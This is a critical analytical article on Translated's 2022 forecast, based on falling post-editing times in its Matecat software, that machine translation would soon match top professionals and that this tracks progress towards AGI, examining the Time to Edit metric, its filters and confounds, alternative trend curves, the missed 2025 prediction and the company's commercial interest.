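# Criticism of Marco Trombetti's forecast of AGI from translation editing times

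## What Trombetti claimed and how the argument runs

Machine translation (MT) is translation by software. In professional work a person often checks and corrects the output, a step called post-editing. In 2022 Marco Trombetti, chief executive of the Italian company Translated, presented years of records in which professional translators spent less and less time on this step. From the trend he forecast that machines would match top professionals within the decade, at least in the major languages. He also offered the trend as a measure of how fast AI in general was approaching "singularity", a loose term that often means the point at which machines become more intelligent than people. His company's publicity linked the result to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks, though definitions vary.

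The forecast spread well beyond the translation industry. In March 2026, OKDiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* was still presenting the 2022 figures as current.

### Trombetti and Translated

Trombetti, a computer scientist, had a commercial interest in the progress he was measuring. He founded Translated in 1999 with his wife, the linguist Isabelle Andrieu, as he recounted in *The approaching singularity*, an interview with the trade magazine MultiLingual. The company sells machine translation, as well as translations that professionals produce with it. The trade news outlet Slator put its 2021 revenue at 51 million US dollars and its customers at more than 150,000, among them Google, Airbnb and Uber. At the time of the forecast, Translated's main translation engine was ModernMT, which learns from translators' corrections as they make them. Lara, a newer system, followed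 in 2024, and the company announced a third version in July 2026 in *Introducing Lara 3*. Trombetti also runs Pi Campus, a fund that had invested in 64 AI companies by November 2023, according to his statement to Italy's Chamber of Deputies, *Testo dell'intervento di Marco Trombetti* (2023).

The measurements come from Matecat, the company's editing software. Matecat began as an EU-funded research project, and Translated and its academic partners released it as open-source software in 2014. Translators see the text in segments, usually one sentence each, with a suggested translation to accept or fix. The software records the total time a translator spends on each segment, including any later visits.

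### The talk and the announcement

Trombetti previewed the findings in September 2022 at the conference of the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas (AMTA) in Orlando. *The 15th Conference of the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas* (Larocca, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) lists him as keynote speaker of the track for users and providers of machine translation, but the proceedings volume for that track includes no paper by him on the data. He also showed much the same graph at SlatorCon Remote, an online industry conference.

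The written version appeared on 21 December, about three months after the Orlando talk. In it, Translated (2022) announced that it had quantified how fast AI is approaching singularity "for the first time in history". The company published a fuller account on its website, titled *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, and sent journalists a press release titled *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI*.

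Trombetti explained most clearly what he thought was new about the method in a podcast interview from the same month, Slator's *Translated CEO Marco Trombetti on their Singularity in AI research* (2022). He said the futurist Ray Kurzweil had dated the singularity by estimating how much computation and data a general AI would need and when they would be available. Trombetti instead extrapolated from translation editing times, which had been falling for years, without estimating what a general AI would need.

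### Time to Edit

That quantity is Time to Edit (TTE). For a single segment the definition is

> TTE = seconds spent post-editing the segment ÷ number of source-language words in it

and the published figure is an average over a great many segments. A translator who spends 30 seconds on a 12-word sentence has a TTE of 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5 seconds per word.

The published method doesn't make clear whether Translated averaged the segments' per-word times or divided total time by total words. Suppose the same translator spends 30 seconds on a twelve-word sentence, or 2.5 seconds per word, and 4 seconds on a four-word heading, or 1 second per word. Averaging the two scores gives 1.75 seconds per word, while dividing total time by total words gives 34 ÷ 16, or about 2.1. Translated wrote of averaging "over many text segments", which suggests the first method, where a short heading counts as much as a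 long sentence. This would distort the trend only if the mix of short and long segments changed over the years, but the whole decline is only a second and a half, so even a small distortion could matter.

The average editing time was about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and about 2 seconds by 2022. (Trombetti also gave Slator a figure of 4.55 seconds for 2007, before Matecat existed.) The target is 1 second per word because even a flawless translation takes time to read and approve, which Trombetti put at about one second per word, or ten seconds for a sentence. At these rates, a ten-word sentence took 35 seconds to correct in 2015 and 20 seconds in 2022. At the one-second threshold, the translator would spend 10 seconds reading it and change nothing.

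Translated says its records cover more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. Trombetti gave Slator a lower figure of about 100,000 translators and said that 10,000 of them had generated 90% of the data. He said that was still a lot of people, but most of the 136,000 can have contributed very little. The trend line uses only some of the edits because Translated first filtered them by language, type of job and editing time.

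### A narrow claim and a broad one

The publicity joined two claims that need separating.

Trombetti's narrow claim is only about translation. He calls its end point the "language singularity", the moment when top professionals spend no more time editing a machine's translation than a colleague's. The journalist Andrew Warner, whose MultiLingual feature is the fullest published discussion of the forecast, treats this as close to what others call human parity. Human parity means that machine translation equals professional human translation in quality under some stated test, and the choice of test matters a good deal.

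Trombetti and his company, Translated, have described more than one test. In its full account, Translated compared the machine's output with a colleague's translation "which doesn't require any editing". In the press release, it compared the output with a translation that a peer had completed, flawless or not. By the company's own figures, a machine translation that one top translator has corrected still contains around 10 linguistic errors per thousand words. If colleagues' unaided work has a similar error rate, checking it must involve some correcting and should take more than one second per word. A machine could then match an ordinary good colleague while TTE was still above the one-second threshold, which belongs to the stricter comparison with a perfect translation.

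Trombetti told Slator that the company uses an even stricter definition internally. The machine must make fewer than five minor errors per thousand words, about what a translator and a reviewer achieve together. It must also deliver in under 500 milliseconds, at less than a thousandth of the human price. He said the price condition is needed because Translated could already build a much larger system that would be very good, and sometimes better than a human, but would cost ten times as much as one. Wooten's *Human Translation Skills Needed Today and After the Singularity* attributes the same speed and price limits to the AMTA talk, but describes the quality condition as editing time compared with a colleague's translation. It clearly separates this practical definition from definitions of singularity that include AGI. Editing time doesn't measure price or speed of delivery, so the TTE graph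 can't show how close the machine is to meeting this fuller standard.

Translated worded the broad claim, which is about AI in general, in two different ways. In its press release, it stated that many AI researchers believe solving translation "is equivalent to" producing AGI. In the full account on its website, it stated that they believe solving translation is "the closest thing to" producing AGI. Neither text names any of the researchers. If the two achievements are equivalent, a machine that has solved translation is a general intelligence, or as good as one, but if translation is only the closest thing, such a machine could still be a little or a long way short of AGI.

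The company reasoned that natural language is by far the hardest problem in AI and that handling it "requires accurate modeling of reality". *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, a post on the blog of its translation engine, ModernMT, similarly describes translation as "AI-complete", a label for problems so hard that solving one would take general intelligence, and therefore as a good proxy for AGI.

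Trombetti's own statements are usually milder than this. "MT is simply a good predictor of what is coming next in AI," he said in TNW's *AI translation firm unveils 'world-first' timeline to singularity* (2023). He similarly told the Italian deputies that watching translation can help people understand what is about to arrive in other fields. Translation could be a predictor in this sense without any deep link to intelligence, simply because new techniques reach it early. For example, researchers first applied the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, to MT. But the broad claim did not come only from the press office, since Trombetti told Slator that the aim had been to predict the approach of singularity "in general, not just in the language".

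### Trombetti's qualifications

Trombetti expressed several reservations that the headlines left out. He told TNW that it would happen within the decade "at least for the top 10 languages in a context of average complexity". He thought it had already happened in a few languages and specialist fields, and that for some rare ones "it may never come". He told MultiLingual, "It's hard to make a prediction of when it'll happen," and acknowledged that the last stretch might be more complex and take more years. He told his SlatorCon audience that "we are still very far from the solution", since the best systems of the day learned ten times less from their data than people do.

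A critic who ignores these concessions is attacking a cruder forecast than the one Trombetti made. But they all concern when and where machines will match translators, not the step from translation to general intelligence. The remark about rare languages makes that step harder to accept, because an AI with the full range of human abilities should be able to learn a rare language too.

### The four premises

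Translated never set its reasoning out in steps. Put together from its texts and Trombetti's interviews, the argument has four premises.

Few people have criticised the forecast in print at any length. The main specialist sceptic is Christopher Kurz, head of translation management at the wind turbine maker ENERCON. Warner interviewed him and Olga Beregovaya of the translation company Smartling, who had reservations about the idea of human parity. Press articles that express doubts include those in TNW and OKDiario and PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence*. These criticisms concern different premises, and some of the more serious objections come from other sources.

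1. TTE measures the quality of machine translation. Trombetti's case for it is that time captures mental effort which a count of changed characters misses, as when a one-letter correction takes a long look at the whole sentence. Research on post-editing bears on this premise, as does Kurz's complaint about the yardsticks people use for MT. So do questions that arise from the published method itself, such as which sentences Translated discarded and what happened when translators switched to a new engine.

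2. The decline in TTE is linear and will continue. Translated called the straightness of the line surprising and offered only an "initial hypothesis" to explain it. The objections here come mostly from analysis of the published figures, and Trombetti's own remark about a slower last stretch points the same way.

3. Reaching one second per word means human parity. Kurz and Beregovaya both raised doubts about what parity is and how anyone should test for it, and translation researchers have disputed earlier announcements that machines had achieved it. The gap between a perfect translation and a colleague's ordinary one, described above, is a further difficulty, and it comes from comparing the company's own definitions.

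4. Human parity in translation signals AGI. This is where PC Gamer and OKDiario aimed their criticism. TNW's doubt was about Trombetti's definition of singularity, the word that carries the argument from translation to AI at large.

The narrow claim needs only the first three premises, and it can hold even if the second is flawed. If the trend line bends, the predicted date changes, but the significance of reaching one second per word doesn't. The broad claim needs all four premises and another that isn't listed, because Translated said it had measured the speed of progress towards AGI. Even if a perfect translator would have to be a general intelligence, it wouldn't follow that a machine halfway down the TTE graph is halfway to being one. For the graph to show that speed, each tenth of a second off the editing time would have to be a comparable step towards general intelligence. The ModernMT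 post comes close to asserting this when it says that progress in MT can mean "we are that much closer to reaching AGI", but it offers no argument for it.

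## Does Time to Edit measure translation quality?

BLEU, long the standard automatic score for machine translation, measures how much a machine's output overlaps with an existing human translation. Edit distance, another common score, counts the changes needed to turn the output into the finished text. Translated argues that both scores leave out the work of finding errors. If a machine writes "the valve is now safe to open" where the source means "not safe", the translator may have to read the source twice to notice the error, even though correcting it changes only one letter.

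This is a good argument, and the translation software company Phrase makes it too. In *98*, Phrase prefers editing time to edit distance because counting keystrokes leaves out the thinking. *Time Is Effort* (2025) applies the idea outside translation, using post-editing time to evaluate grammar-correction tools.

The best outside evidence from working translators is in Terribile (2023), *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, a study of records from the company TranslateMedia. The records cover 90 million words and 879 linguists in 11 language pairs, ten of them out of English, from January 2019 to mid-June 2021. Linguists post-edited almost 24 million words and translated the rest themselves. The software logged their time and deleted idle periods longer than two minutes. Post-editors who changed more of the machine's text tended to work more slowly, but the correlation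 was only −0.37, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Edit distance is therefore a poor substitute for measuring time, as Translated says.

In the same records, speed varied with the language, the job and the person, so time isn't necessarily a good stand-in for quality. Post-editing was 66% faster than human translation on average, but the figure ranged from 130% faster for English to French to 7% slower for English to Swedish. The middle half of post-editing jobs ran at 530 to 1,440 words an hour, or about 6.8 to 2.5 seconds per word. Translated's 2022 average of 2 seconds per word is 1,800 words an hour, faster than at least three-quarters of TranslateMedia's post-editing jobs. Translated's drafts weren't necessarily better, since TranslateMedia's post-editing was mostly of marketing copy and the two companies chose and timed their segments differently.

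Terribile also warns that averages can mislead. From English to Polish, post-editing looked 18% faster than human translation, but it was 4% slower without the outliers, which were 11% of the post-editing jobs. One outlier had a recorded speed of 9,721 words an hour, which would barely give a very fast reader time to read the source and the translation, let alone edit. Averaging words per hour gives very fast jobs a lot of weight. Translated measures TTE in seconds per word, which gives very slow jobs more weight instead, so TTE wouldn't be distorted in quite this way. But Translated published only averages, which can't show whether most translators sped up or a minority sped up a great deal.

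### Experiments with better and worse drafts

Company records can't isolate the effect of the draft. An experiment can, by giving comparable translators drafts of different quality.

In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) had 15 professionals edit 99 segments of English text translated into Czech. The drafts came from 13 machine translation systems, with an existing human translation mixed in unlabelled. Better systems led to fewer changes, but not reliably to less editing time. Each additional BLEU point was associated with 0.044 seconds more per word across all 13 systems, but 0.514 seconds less among the best eight. Zouhar and colleagues took the two slopes as a sign of the relationship's uncertainty and concluded that the link between machine translation quality and editing time is weak.

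Translated could fairly answer that BLEU is a measure it distrusts. Editing time did distinguish the human translation, which took 3.17 seconds per word to edit, against an overall average of 5.66. With only 15 editors, differences between people could also easily hide differences between systems. Two billion edits would average out most of that noise, but not any influence that pushed most translators in the same direction year after year.

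In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) reports a larger experiment with a result more favourable to TTE. Merali randomly assigned 300 professional translators either one of 13 large language models or no AI help, and paid bonuses for work that expert graders scored highly. For each tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model, translators finished 12.3% sooner and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Because the assignment was random, practice or a change in the workforce can't explain the difference, and the higher grades suggest that translators didn't save time by being careless. The experiment is good evidence that better AI shortens professionals' work, although the translators used the model however they liked on ten-minute tasks rather than correcting segments in Matecat.

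Translators who had been slower than the median on a first task without AI saved 21.1% per tenfold increase, while the faster ones saved 4.9%. The same improvement in AI could therefore produce a steep or a shallow decline in editing time, depending on which translators a company employs.

### What else could have shortened the times

Between 2015 and 2022, the editing software, the translators and the MT engines could all change at the same time. Translated discusses two influences on Time to Edit besides MT quality: changes in Matecat and changes in the standard of the translators' finished work. The other confounds in this section follow from its description of the method.

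**Changes in Matecat.** If the software became quicker to use, TTE would fall without any improvement in the drafts, and the trend would exaggerate progress in MT. Translated replies, without giving figures, that the effect is of a "smaller order of magnitude" than the typical TTE and that the time spent on perfect translations has stayed stable. If "smaller order of magnitude" means about a tenth, the effect could be 0.2 to 0.35 seconds per word, between an eighth and a quarter of the whole decline. The stable time on perfect translations is relevant, but it would not reflect changes such as a better glossary search or a quicker way to repeat a correction, which would save time only on sentences that need changes.

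An experiment partly funded by Imminent, Translated's research centre, suggests that the interface can affect editing a good deal. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, recruited 42 professionals and had some edit machine translations with suspect words highlighted, while others edited the same text without highlights. Those with highlights made more than twice as many edits from English to Italian, but a third fewer from English to Dutch. Two-thirds of the translators who used highlights were up to twice as slow with them on biomedical texts, and two-thirds were up to three times as fast on social media posts. No type of highlighting made editing faster across the board. A new feature could therefore bias TTE in either direction, though highlighting is a more intrusive change than most software updates.

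**Practice.** Translators who post-edit for years probably get quicker at it, which would also exaggerate progress in MT. There is little direct evidence for this. Lesznyák (2026), in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I*, timed students at the beginning and end of their training. Those who translated from scratch became almost 8 minutes faster, while those who post-edited became 3.63 minutes faster, which wasn't statistically significant in a small sample. Lesznyák suggests that post-editors may have less room to speed up, because they save typing from the first day and comparing two texts remains conscious work. But the students had no courses in post-editing, and a professional who has used one program for thousands of hours may improve in ways that they didn't.

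Translators can also save time by correcting less. They set their own rate per word, according to Translated's *We open up better ways of working*, so anyone who edits faster earns more per hour. This creates an incentive to hurry at any rate per word, even when the pay isn't poor. Fairwork, an Oxford-based project that rates working conditions on online platforms, found evidence that Translated's workers earned at least the minimum wage after costs. Translators also know that they are being timed, because both they and project managers can see the editing times, according to the guide to Matecat's *Quality report*.

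People may also come to trust the machine too much. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) describes "gradual overreliance", in which a run of unproblematic suggestions leads people to approve the next one without much thought. The paper is about people who mark errors in translations, but post-editors do similar work. In *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft*, Translated warns of a related "fluency trap", where an editor may miss a serious error because the sentence around it reads well. An MT engine that made its mistakes harder to see would lower TTE and harm the finished text.

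The evidence on whether speed comes from carelessness is mixed. Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between how fast people edited and how much they improved the text, which supports TTE. But they also planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed statements and altered numbers. Editors with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these than editors without, so professionals working on plain text do leave some serious errors uncorrected.

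Translated replies that the number of errors left in finished translations "has not significantly changed". That makes a collapse in standards unlikely, but they could still have slipped gradually, because better drafts should have produced better final texts. By the company's figures, a machine draft has about 50 errors per thousand words and a top translator leaves about 10, removing 80% of them. If an earlier engine made 100 errors and the translator left 10, the translator removed 90%. An unchanged final error rate would then mean that translators now catch a smaller share of the errors. The remaining errors may be subtler, because the engines stopped making the obvious mistakes first, or translators may stop looking once a text seems good enough. If the error rates come from the same jobs as the editing times, standards would also look stable partly because Translated kept only jobs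 "delivered at a high level of quality".

**Selection of translators.** Translated uses a ranking system called T-Rank to help assign work. Its more than 30 factors include timeliness and daily turnaround, according to Translated's *T-Rank*, and it learns from feedback on its choices. A constant preference for fast translators would lower TTE in every year without changing the slope. But if the system got better at finding fast people, or at matching specialists to texts they could check without looking anything up, average TTE would fall even if the MT stayed the same. An influx of slower newcomers would raise it. The translator's identity matters a lot. When Sarti and colleagues removed the identities of translators and segments from their statistical model, the share of variation in editing time it explained dropped from 93% to 41%.

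The early data, from 2015 and 2016, come from translators using Google's statistical MT, which built translations from patterns counted in existing ones. Google's neural system followed, and then ModernMT, which almost all of Translated's translators adopted after its introduction in 2018. These changes saved real time by improving the drafts, but ModernMT also learns from corrections. If a translator keeps changing "user" to "customer", the engine starts to suggest "customer", which saves the translator time on every later page even though the engine has become no better at anyone else's text. Some of the decline in editing time after 2018 may therefore reflect adaptation to particular people and jobs, in which case it would overstate the general progress of MT.

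Most of these biases would make MT look as if it had improved faster than it did, but the drafts probably did improve, especially given Merali's result. Translated could help measure these biases by publishing the trend for only those translators who worked throughout the period, which would remove the effect of selection. To control for the rest, it could have today's translators edit the same texts in the same version of Matecat, with some drafts from the 2015 engine and some from the latest one.

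### What the filters remove

For its trend line, Translated kept only sentences for which the software had found no similar earlier translation to reuse. It also removed conversions between varieties of one language, such as British and American English. Both choices make sense for a measure of machine translation.

The restriction to six target languages (English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) matters more. Translated chose them because they have plenty of data and MT already worked well in them, so the average TTE is almost certainly lower than it would be across all languages. Terribile's Swedish and Polish figures show that results in one language may not hold in another. Excluding large customers, by contrast, makes the published figure more conservative, because their jobs use heavily customised engines and the company says their TTE is "far better than average".

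Translated also dropped segments that took more than 10 seconds per word. Some limit is necessary because translators sometimes leave a sentence open while they do something else, such as answer the phone. Zouhar and colleagues recorded one time of 1,482 seconds per word. But a limit also removes sentences that were hard to fix, and bad engines presumably produced more of those. The filter would then have lowered the early years' figures most and made the decline look smaller than it was. There is no agreed cutoff. Matecat's guide gives a limit of 25 seconds per word for a different measure, and Phrase discards segments that take more than 30 seconds in total. Phrase found that its limit barely affected large datasets, whereas Zouhar and colleagues found that the choice of filter had a significant impact on their small dataset.

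The most damaging filter removes every segment that the translator left unedited. Translated says it removes them because they "don't provide information about TTE". But the one-second threshold is the time it takes to check a translation that needs no edits, so the graph compares edited segments with a target that describes unedited ones.

An invented example shows the effect. Take 100 segments of equal length in each of two years:

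| | Year A | Year B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left unedited | 20, at 1 second per word | 60, at 1 second per word |
| Edited | 80, at 3.5 seconds per word | 40, at 2.5 seconds per word |
| Average of edited segments only | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Average of all segments | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The filtered average falls by 1 second and the full average by 1.4. In year B, the full average is 0.6 seconds from the threshold, while the filtered average is 1.5 seconds from it. The filtered average leaves out much of the progress, because the biggest improvement was in the number of sentences that needed no work.

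Excluding unedited segments can even make an improvement in MT look like a decline. Phrase, which keeps unedited segments for this reason, gives the example of a five-segment job in which three segments need edits, taking 6, 8 and 10 seconds. After the MT improves, only the 8-second and 10-second edits remain. The average edit time rises from 8 seconds to 9, although the average over all five segments falls from 4.8 to 3.6. This effect also complicates the objection about lighter editing, because a translator who stops making small, optional changes removes those segments from Translated's sample, which may raise the average. Sarti and colleagues found that the decision to leave a segment alone is "highly subjective", so the sample depends on the translators' habits as well as on the MT.

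The filter also affects the forecast date. A sentence that needs a correction should take longer than one second per word, because the translator has to read it and then change it. The average for edited sentences should therefore stay above one second per word however good MT becomes. Even if an engine got 99 of 100 sentences right, the graph would show only the time spent on the other one. If the average did reach one second, the most likely explanation would be that translators were checking less carefully.

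One second per word is fast for checking a person's work. In Terribile's data, second linguists revised human translations at 1,200 to 3,870 words an hour in the middle half of jobs, or 3 to 0.9 seconds per word. Those times include corrections, so they don't contradict Translated's figure for flawless text, but they support the point that an ordinary colleague's translation should take longer. Translated has since described an even lower target, defining singularity in translation in *Time to Edit (TTE)* as the point where TTE "approaches zero". Given its 2022 account of checking time, that could happen only if translators stopped reading the text.

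## Does the trend support a date, and how far can the source be trusted?

Even if editing times fairly measure machine translation and one second per word is the right target, Translated's date still depends on the average editing time continuing to fall as it did between 2015 and 2022.

### Extending the line

The following calculations are original and use only the two rounded averages that Translated published. Time to Edit fell from 3.5 to 2.0 seconds per word in seven years:

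> (3.5 − 2.0) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.214 seconds per year

At that rate, the remaining one-second drop takes 1.0 ÷ 0.214 ≈ 4.7 years. A trend line extended from the end of 2022 therefore reaches the threshold in the second half of 2027.

The published projections were close to this or a little later. Trombetti told Slator there was room to double productivity "in the next five years or so", and TNW also reported about five years. Translated said about six in its press release. Warner gave 2027 or 2028 in *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance*. In a later feature, Warner gave about 2028, while Silvio Gulizia, the company's head of content, said 2027 or 2029 was possible.

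Rounding alone could account for most of this spread. The line would reach the threshold in 5.9 years if the true averages were 3.4 and 2.1 seconds, and in 3.7 years if they were 3.6 and 1.9. The threshold is also approximate, and moving it by a tenth of a second moves the date by almost six months.

Warner's news report gave average editing times of around three seconds in 2017 and just over two in 2022, a fall of about 0.2 seconds a year. The same report put the decline at "a little more than one-tenth of a second per year", which is probably a mistake. That slower rate would delay the threshold until the early 2030s.

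Two billion edits can be used to estimate each year's average very precisely, but the forecast date depends on how that average changes over time, and the data cover only about eight years. On its blog, ModernMT criticised earlier claims of human-level translation for "overreaching extrapolations" from a few hundred sentences. Translated used a much larger sample, but it still had to extrapolate. The field has a poor record with such predictions. Warner recounts that in 1954 the Georgetown University and IBM researchers behind a famous early demonstration of machine translation thought they needed five years at most to perfect translation from Russian into English.

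### Other curves through the same points

If editing time kept falling by 0.214 seconds a year, it would reach zero around 2032 and then become negative, which is impossible. The decline must therefore slow at some point, and Translated's date depends on it not slowing before editing time reaches the one-second threshold.

Suppose instead that one second of checking time is a floor, and that the time above the floor shrinks by the same proportion each year. That excess was 2.5 seconds in 2015 and 1.0 in 2022, so

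> TTE = 1 + 2.5 × 0.4^(t ÷ 7), where t is the number of years since 2015.

The excess then halves about every 5.3 years, so TTE is still about 1.46 seconds in 2028 and approaches one second without reaching it. A third possibility is that the whole editing time, including checking, falls by the same percentage each year. At 7.7% a year, it would reach one second in about 2031.

| TTE in seconds per word | 2015 | 2019 | 2022 | 2026 | 2028 | Reaches one second |
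| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 3.50 | 2.64 | 2.00 | 1.14 | 0.71 | 2027 |
| Same percentage each year | 3.50 | 2.54 | 2.00 | 1.45 | 1.24 | 2031 |
| Levelling off at one second | 3.50 | 2.48 | 2.00 | 1.59 | 1.46 | Never |

Between 2015 and 2022 the straight line and the levelling curve are never more than about 0.17 seconds apart. Choosing between them would require the yearly averages and some measure of their scatter. Translated published a graph, but its written account gives neither. Slator's interviewer, looking at the graph, saw "a little bit of ups and downs", and variations of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds would be enough to hide the difference. Warner's figure for 2017, around three seconds, falls between the line (3.07) and the curve (2.92), so it doesn't clearly favour either.

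Trombetti's figure of 4.55 seconds for 2007 fits the straight line better than the levelling curve. It implies a decline of only 0.13 seconds a year up to 2015, slower than the decline afterwards, whereas the levelling curve would put 2007 above eight seconds. But it's hard to give the figure much weight, because Matecat didn't exist in 2007, so the measurement must have come from some other system, and Trombetti misstated other numbers in the same interview and corrected them.

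After Trombetti showed the graph at SlatorCon, Logrus Global, another language company, raised the objection in print. Its article *The path to signularity is not linear* draws a slowing curve over his projection and argues that each halving of an AI system's error rate takes exponentially more resources. As evidence, the company compared two translation models it had fine-tuned, one with 7.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 4.7 billion. The smaller scored 0.49 on hLEPOR, an automatic comparison with a reference translation, and the larger only 0.60.

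Two models and a score of the kind that Translated distrusts are thin evidence about editing time, and nobody knows how many seconds 0.11 points of hLEPOR would save. Logrus Global also overreached in the opposite direction. It said that many different curves would fit the data, but then called it "certain" that the right one wasn't straight. If the data aren't enough to identify the right curve, they aren't enough to rule out a line that stays straight for another five years.

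The line and the levelling curve are about 0.45 seconds apart by 2026, so a single average from that year's Matecat records, filtered in the same way as before, should make it much easier to choose between them. Translated doesn't appear to have published a TTE average for any year after 2022.

### Why the line might be straight

Translated's researchers had themselves expected progress to slow near the threshold, according to TNW. To explain the straight line, they hypothesized that each unit of progress "requires exponentially more resources than the previous unit", and that the industry supplies those resources. This would produce a straight line, because if editing time falls by a fixed amount b whenever resources double, and resources double every d years, then editing time falls by b ÷ d every year. The hypothesis also answers Logrus Global's point about costs, since rising costs bend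 the line only if spending fails to keep up.

Computer chess offers a precedent for a long linear trend. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, showed on its blog that the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while the underlying technology grew exponentially. But chess ratings have no upper limit, so their rise need not level off, whereas editing time cannot keep falling past a minimum.

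Merali found in an experiment that translators finished 12.3% sooner for each tenfold increase in a model's training computation, which suggests that editing time falls by a fixed percentage rather than a fixed number of seconds. If so, steady exponential growth in computation produces the middle row of the table and a date in the early 2030s. Merali's translators worked on short tasks outside Matecat, so the result may not apply there, but it is the only experimental evidence on the question so far.

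The resources are also hard to quantify. Translated cited computing power that doubles every two years, a volume of translated words that grows by 6.2% a year, and a 44-fold improvement in the efficiency of training algorithms between 2012 and 2019. These figures describe the technology and translation industries as a whole, and the company gave none for its own engines. The rates also differ widely. Algorithms became twice as efficient about every 15 months, while the volume of words would take more than 11 years to double. The rate for computing depends on what is counted. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* reproduces an OpenAI analysis with a doubling time of 3.43 months for the most prominent systems. Depending on which growth rates are chosen, the hypothesis could explain almost any slope.

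One of the three inputs was already facing limits when Translated proposed the hypothesis. Trombetti told Slator that web data could no longer improve machine translation ("We've reached the plateau there") and that further gains needed feedback from translators.

Translated's later use of computing offers a better test of the explanation. The company said in *The Power of Languages* (2024) that it had trained the first version of Lara with 1.2 million GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) and planned to use 20 million in 2025. That is a 17-fold increase in about a year, compared with the 1.4-fold increase that doubling every two years would give. If editing time falls by a fixed amount each time computing doubles, the plan should have produced about eight years' worth of progress from computing in a single year, and TTE should have dropped well below the earlier trend line. Only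 Translated has the data to check whether it did. If TTE stayed on the line, either the explanation is wrong or the extra computing mattered little.

The smoothness of the decline raises a separate problem. Translated expected sudden drops when new types of engine arrived but found none, which it said was probably because translators "were free to adopt the upgrades when they wanted". But it also said in the same account that almost all of them quickly chose ModernMT, and a quick switch to a much better engine should cause a visible drop. If adoption was slow, some of the decline came from translators moving to an engine that already existed, and that source of improvement runs out once everybody has moved.

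On its blog, ModernMT called the gains "highly dependent" on its own architecture and on how efficiently Translated runs its translation work. This may well be true, but it means the slope describes one company's product and workflow, which is a poor basis for dating AI progress in general.

### The forecast for 2025

Two years after the original announcement, Translated brought the date forward. When it launched Lara in November 2024, it said that a more powerful version would reach language singularity in 2025 (Translated, *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System*, 2024). Trombetti made the same promise to the Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, saying that the system would match human performance the next year, "even touching the speed of one second per word" (Sold, *Translator aims for singularity*). In February 2025, the company narrowed the date to the end of that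 year (Translated, 2025).

It didn't happen. Translated's *Toward Universal Understanding*, published in November 2025, said only that the company's new reasoning model, Lara Think, was "approaching single-pass human translation quality". This applied only to the most widely spoken languages and to user-generated content, such as customer reviews. Lara Think took up to ten seconds and cost about as much as a professional translation. By the strict definition Trombetti gave Slator in 2022, it would have failed on speed and price even with perfect quality.

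The next date was 2026. In August of that year the Lara website, Translated's *The world's most reliable AI translator*, still had a milestone headed "Reaching language singularity". Under it, Translated wrote that "by 2026" a new Lara model was expected to match the top 1% of professional translators in the most widely used language pairs. Lara 3 became generally available on 16 October, according to Translated's *What's new* (2026). By late November Translated had replaced the milestone with one about Lara 3 outperforming general-purpose AI models. Translated may have been routinely updating a marketing page, but the new entry doesn't mention language singularity.

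Elsewhere, the company's descriptions of the timing vary. Translated's *Machine Translation Post-Editing*, a guide that was online in June 2026, describes singularity as a "long-term goal". In an article on its website that September, Translated said it was "rapidly approaching" singularity.

The original projection of about 2028 isn't due yet, and the failure of the 2025 forecast doesn't refute it. On the straight line, TTE would still have been about 1.36 seconds in 2025, so the forecast for that year required progress to speed up sharply. The company based that forecast on an "early evaluation" of Lara instead of the trend. Its failure therefore counts more against the company's judgement about its next model than against the trend.

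### From editing times to accuracy ratings

The later announcements are hard to compare with the original forecast because Translated also changed what it reported. In 2024 it emphasised errors per thousand words (EPT). Trombetti told Sold that Lara made 2.5, down from 11 the year before, compared with 4.6 for an average translator and 1 for a perfect one. The company's own announcement gave Lara's figure as 2.4.

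These numbers don't match the company's 2022 figures, which were about 50 errors for raw machine translation and about 10 for a text corrected by a top translator. If the counts were comparable, machine translation would have improved 20-fold in two years, and an average translator in 2024 would have made fewer than half as many errors as a top one left in 2022. A change in the texts or in the scoring is more likely. Reviewers calculate EPT from error points, and according to Translated's guide, users can change the categories and severity levels, so two EPT figures can't be reliably compared unless the reviewers used the same scheme. In September 2026, Translated's *Localization Efficiency Metrics* still gave about 50 as typical for raw machine translation.

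The company deserves some credit for holding out for the level of top professionals. Lara's 2.5 seems to meet Trombetti's internal standard of fewer than five minor errors, so the company could have declared the quality part of its goal achieved in 2024.

The measure changed again in June 2025, when Translated's *Introducing Lara V2* (2025) reported that three expert linguists preferred the second version's output up to 46% more often than the previous model's. For Lara 3, the main figure was that at least two of three professional translators rated 82% of its translations accurate, in a test of 16,800 translations from English into 21 languages. Translated calls these translations "accurate" in one place on the Lara website and "perfect" in another. The difference matters because the company defined singularity in 2022 by reference to a perfect translation. The published comparison also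 includes no translations by humans, so readers can't tell whether a good professional would have scored 85% or 99%.

Blind ratings are a sensible way to compare competing products, and ModernMT was already recommending them for that purpose when it publicised the TTE graph. They also avoid most of the problems with timing people at work. But there is no way to convert the 82% figure into seconds per word and plot it on the 2022 graph.

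### Translated's commercial interest

Translated collected the editing times in its own software, most of the translators used its engine, and the company chose which results to publish. It also had a commercial interest in the forecast. In the December 2022 announcement, it estimated that reaching singularity in translation would increase requests for professional translations tenfold and demand for machine translation at least a hundredfold. Those are its two main products. The estimate was also reassuring for the freelancers whose corrections improve the engine. Trombetti repeated the same multiples when launching Lara in 2024 and again in February 2025, when the company announced a $100 million investment in research and development.

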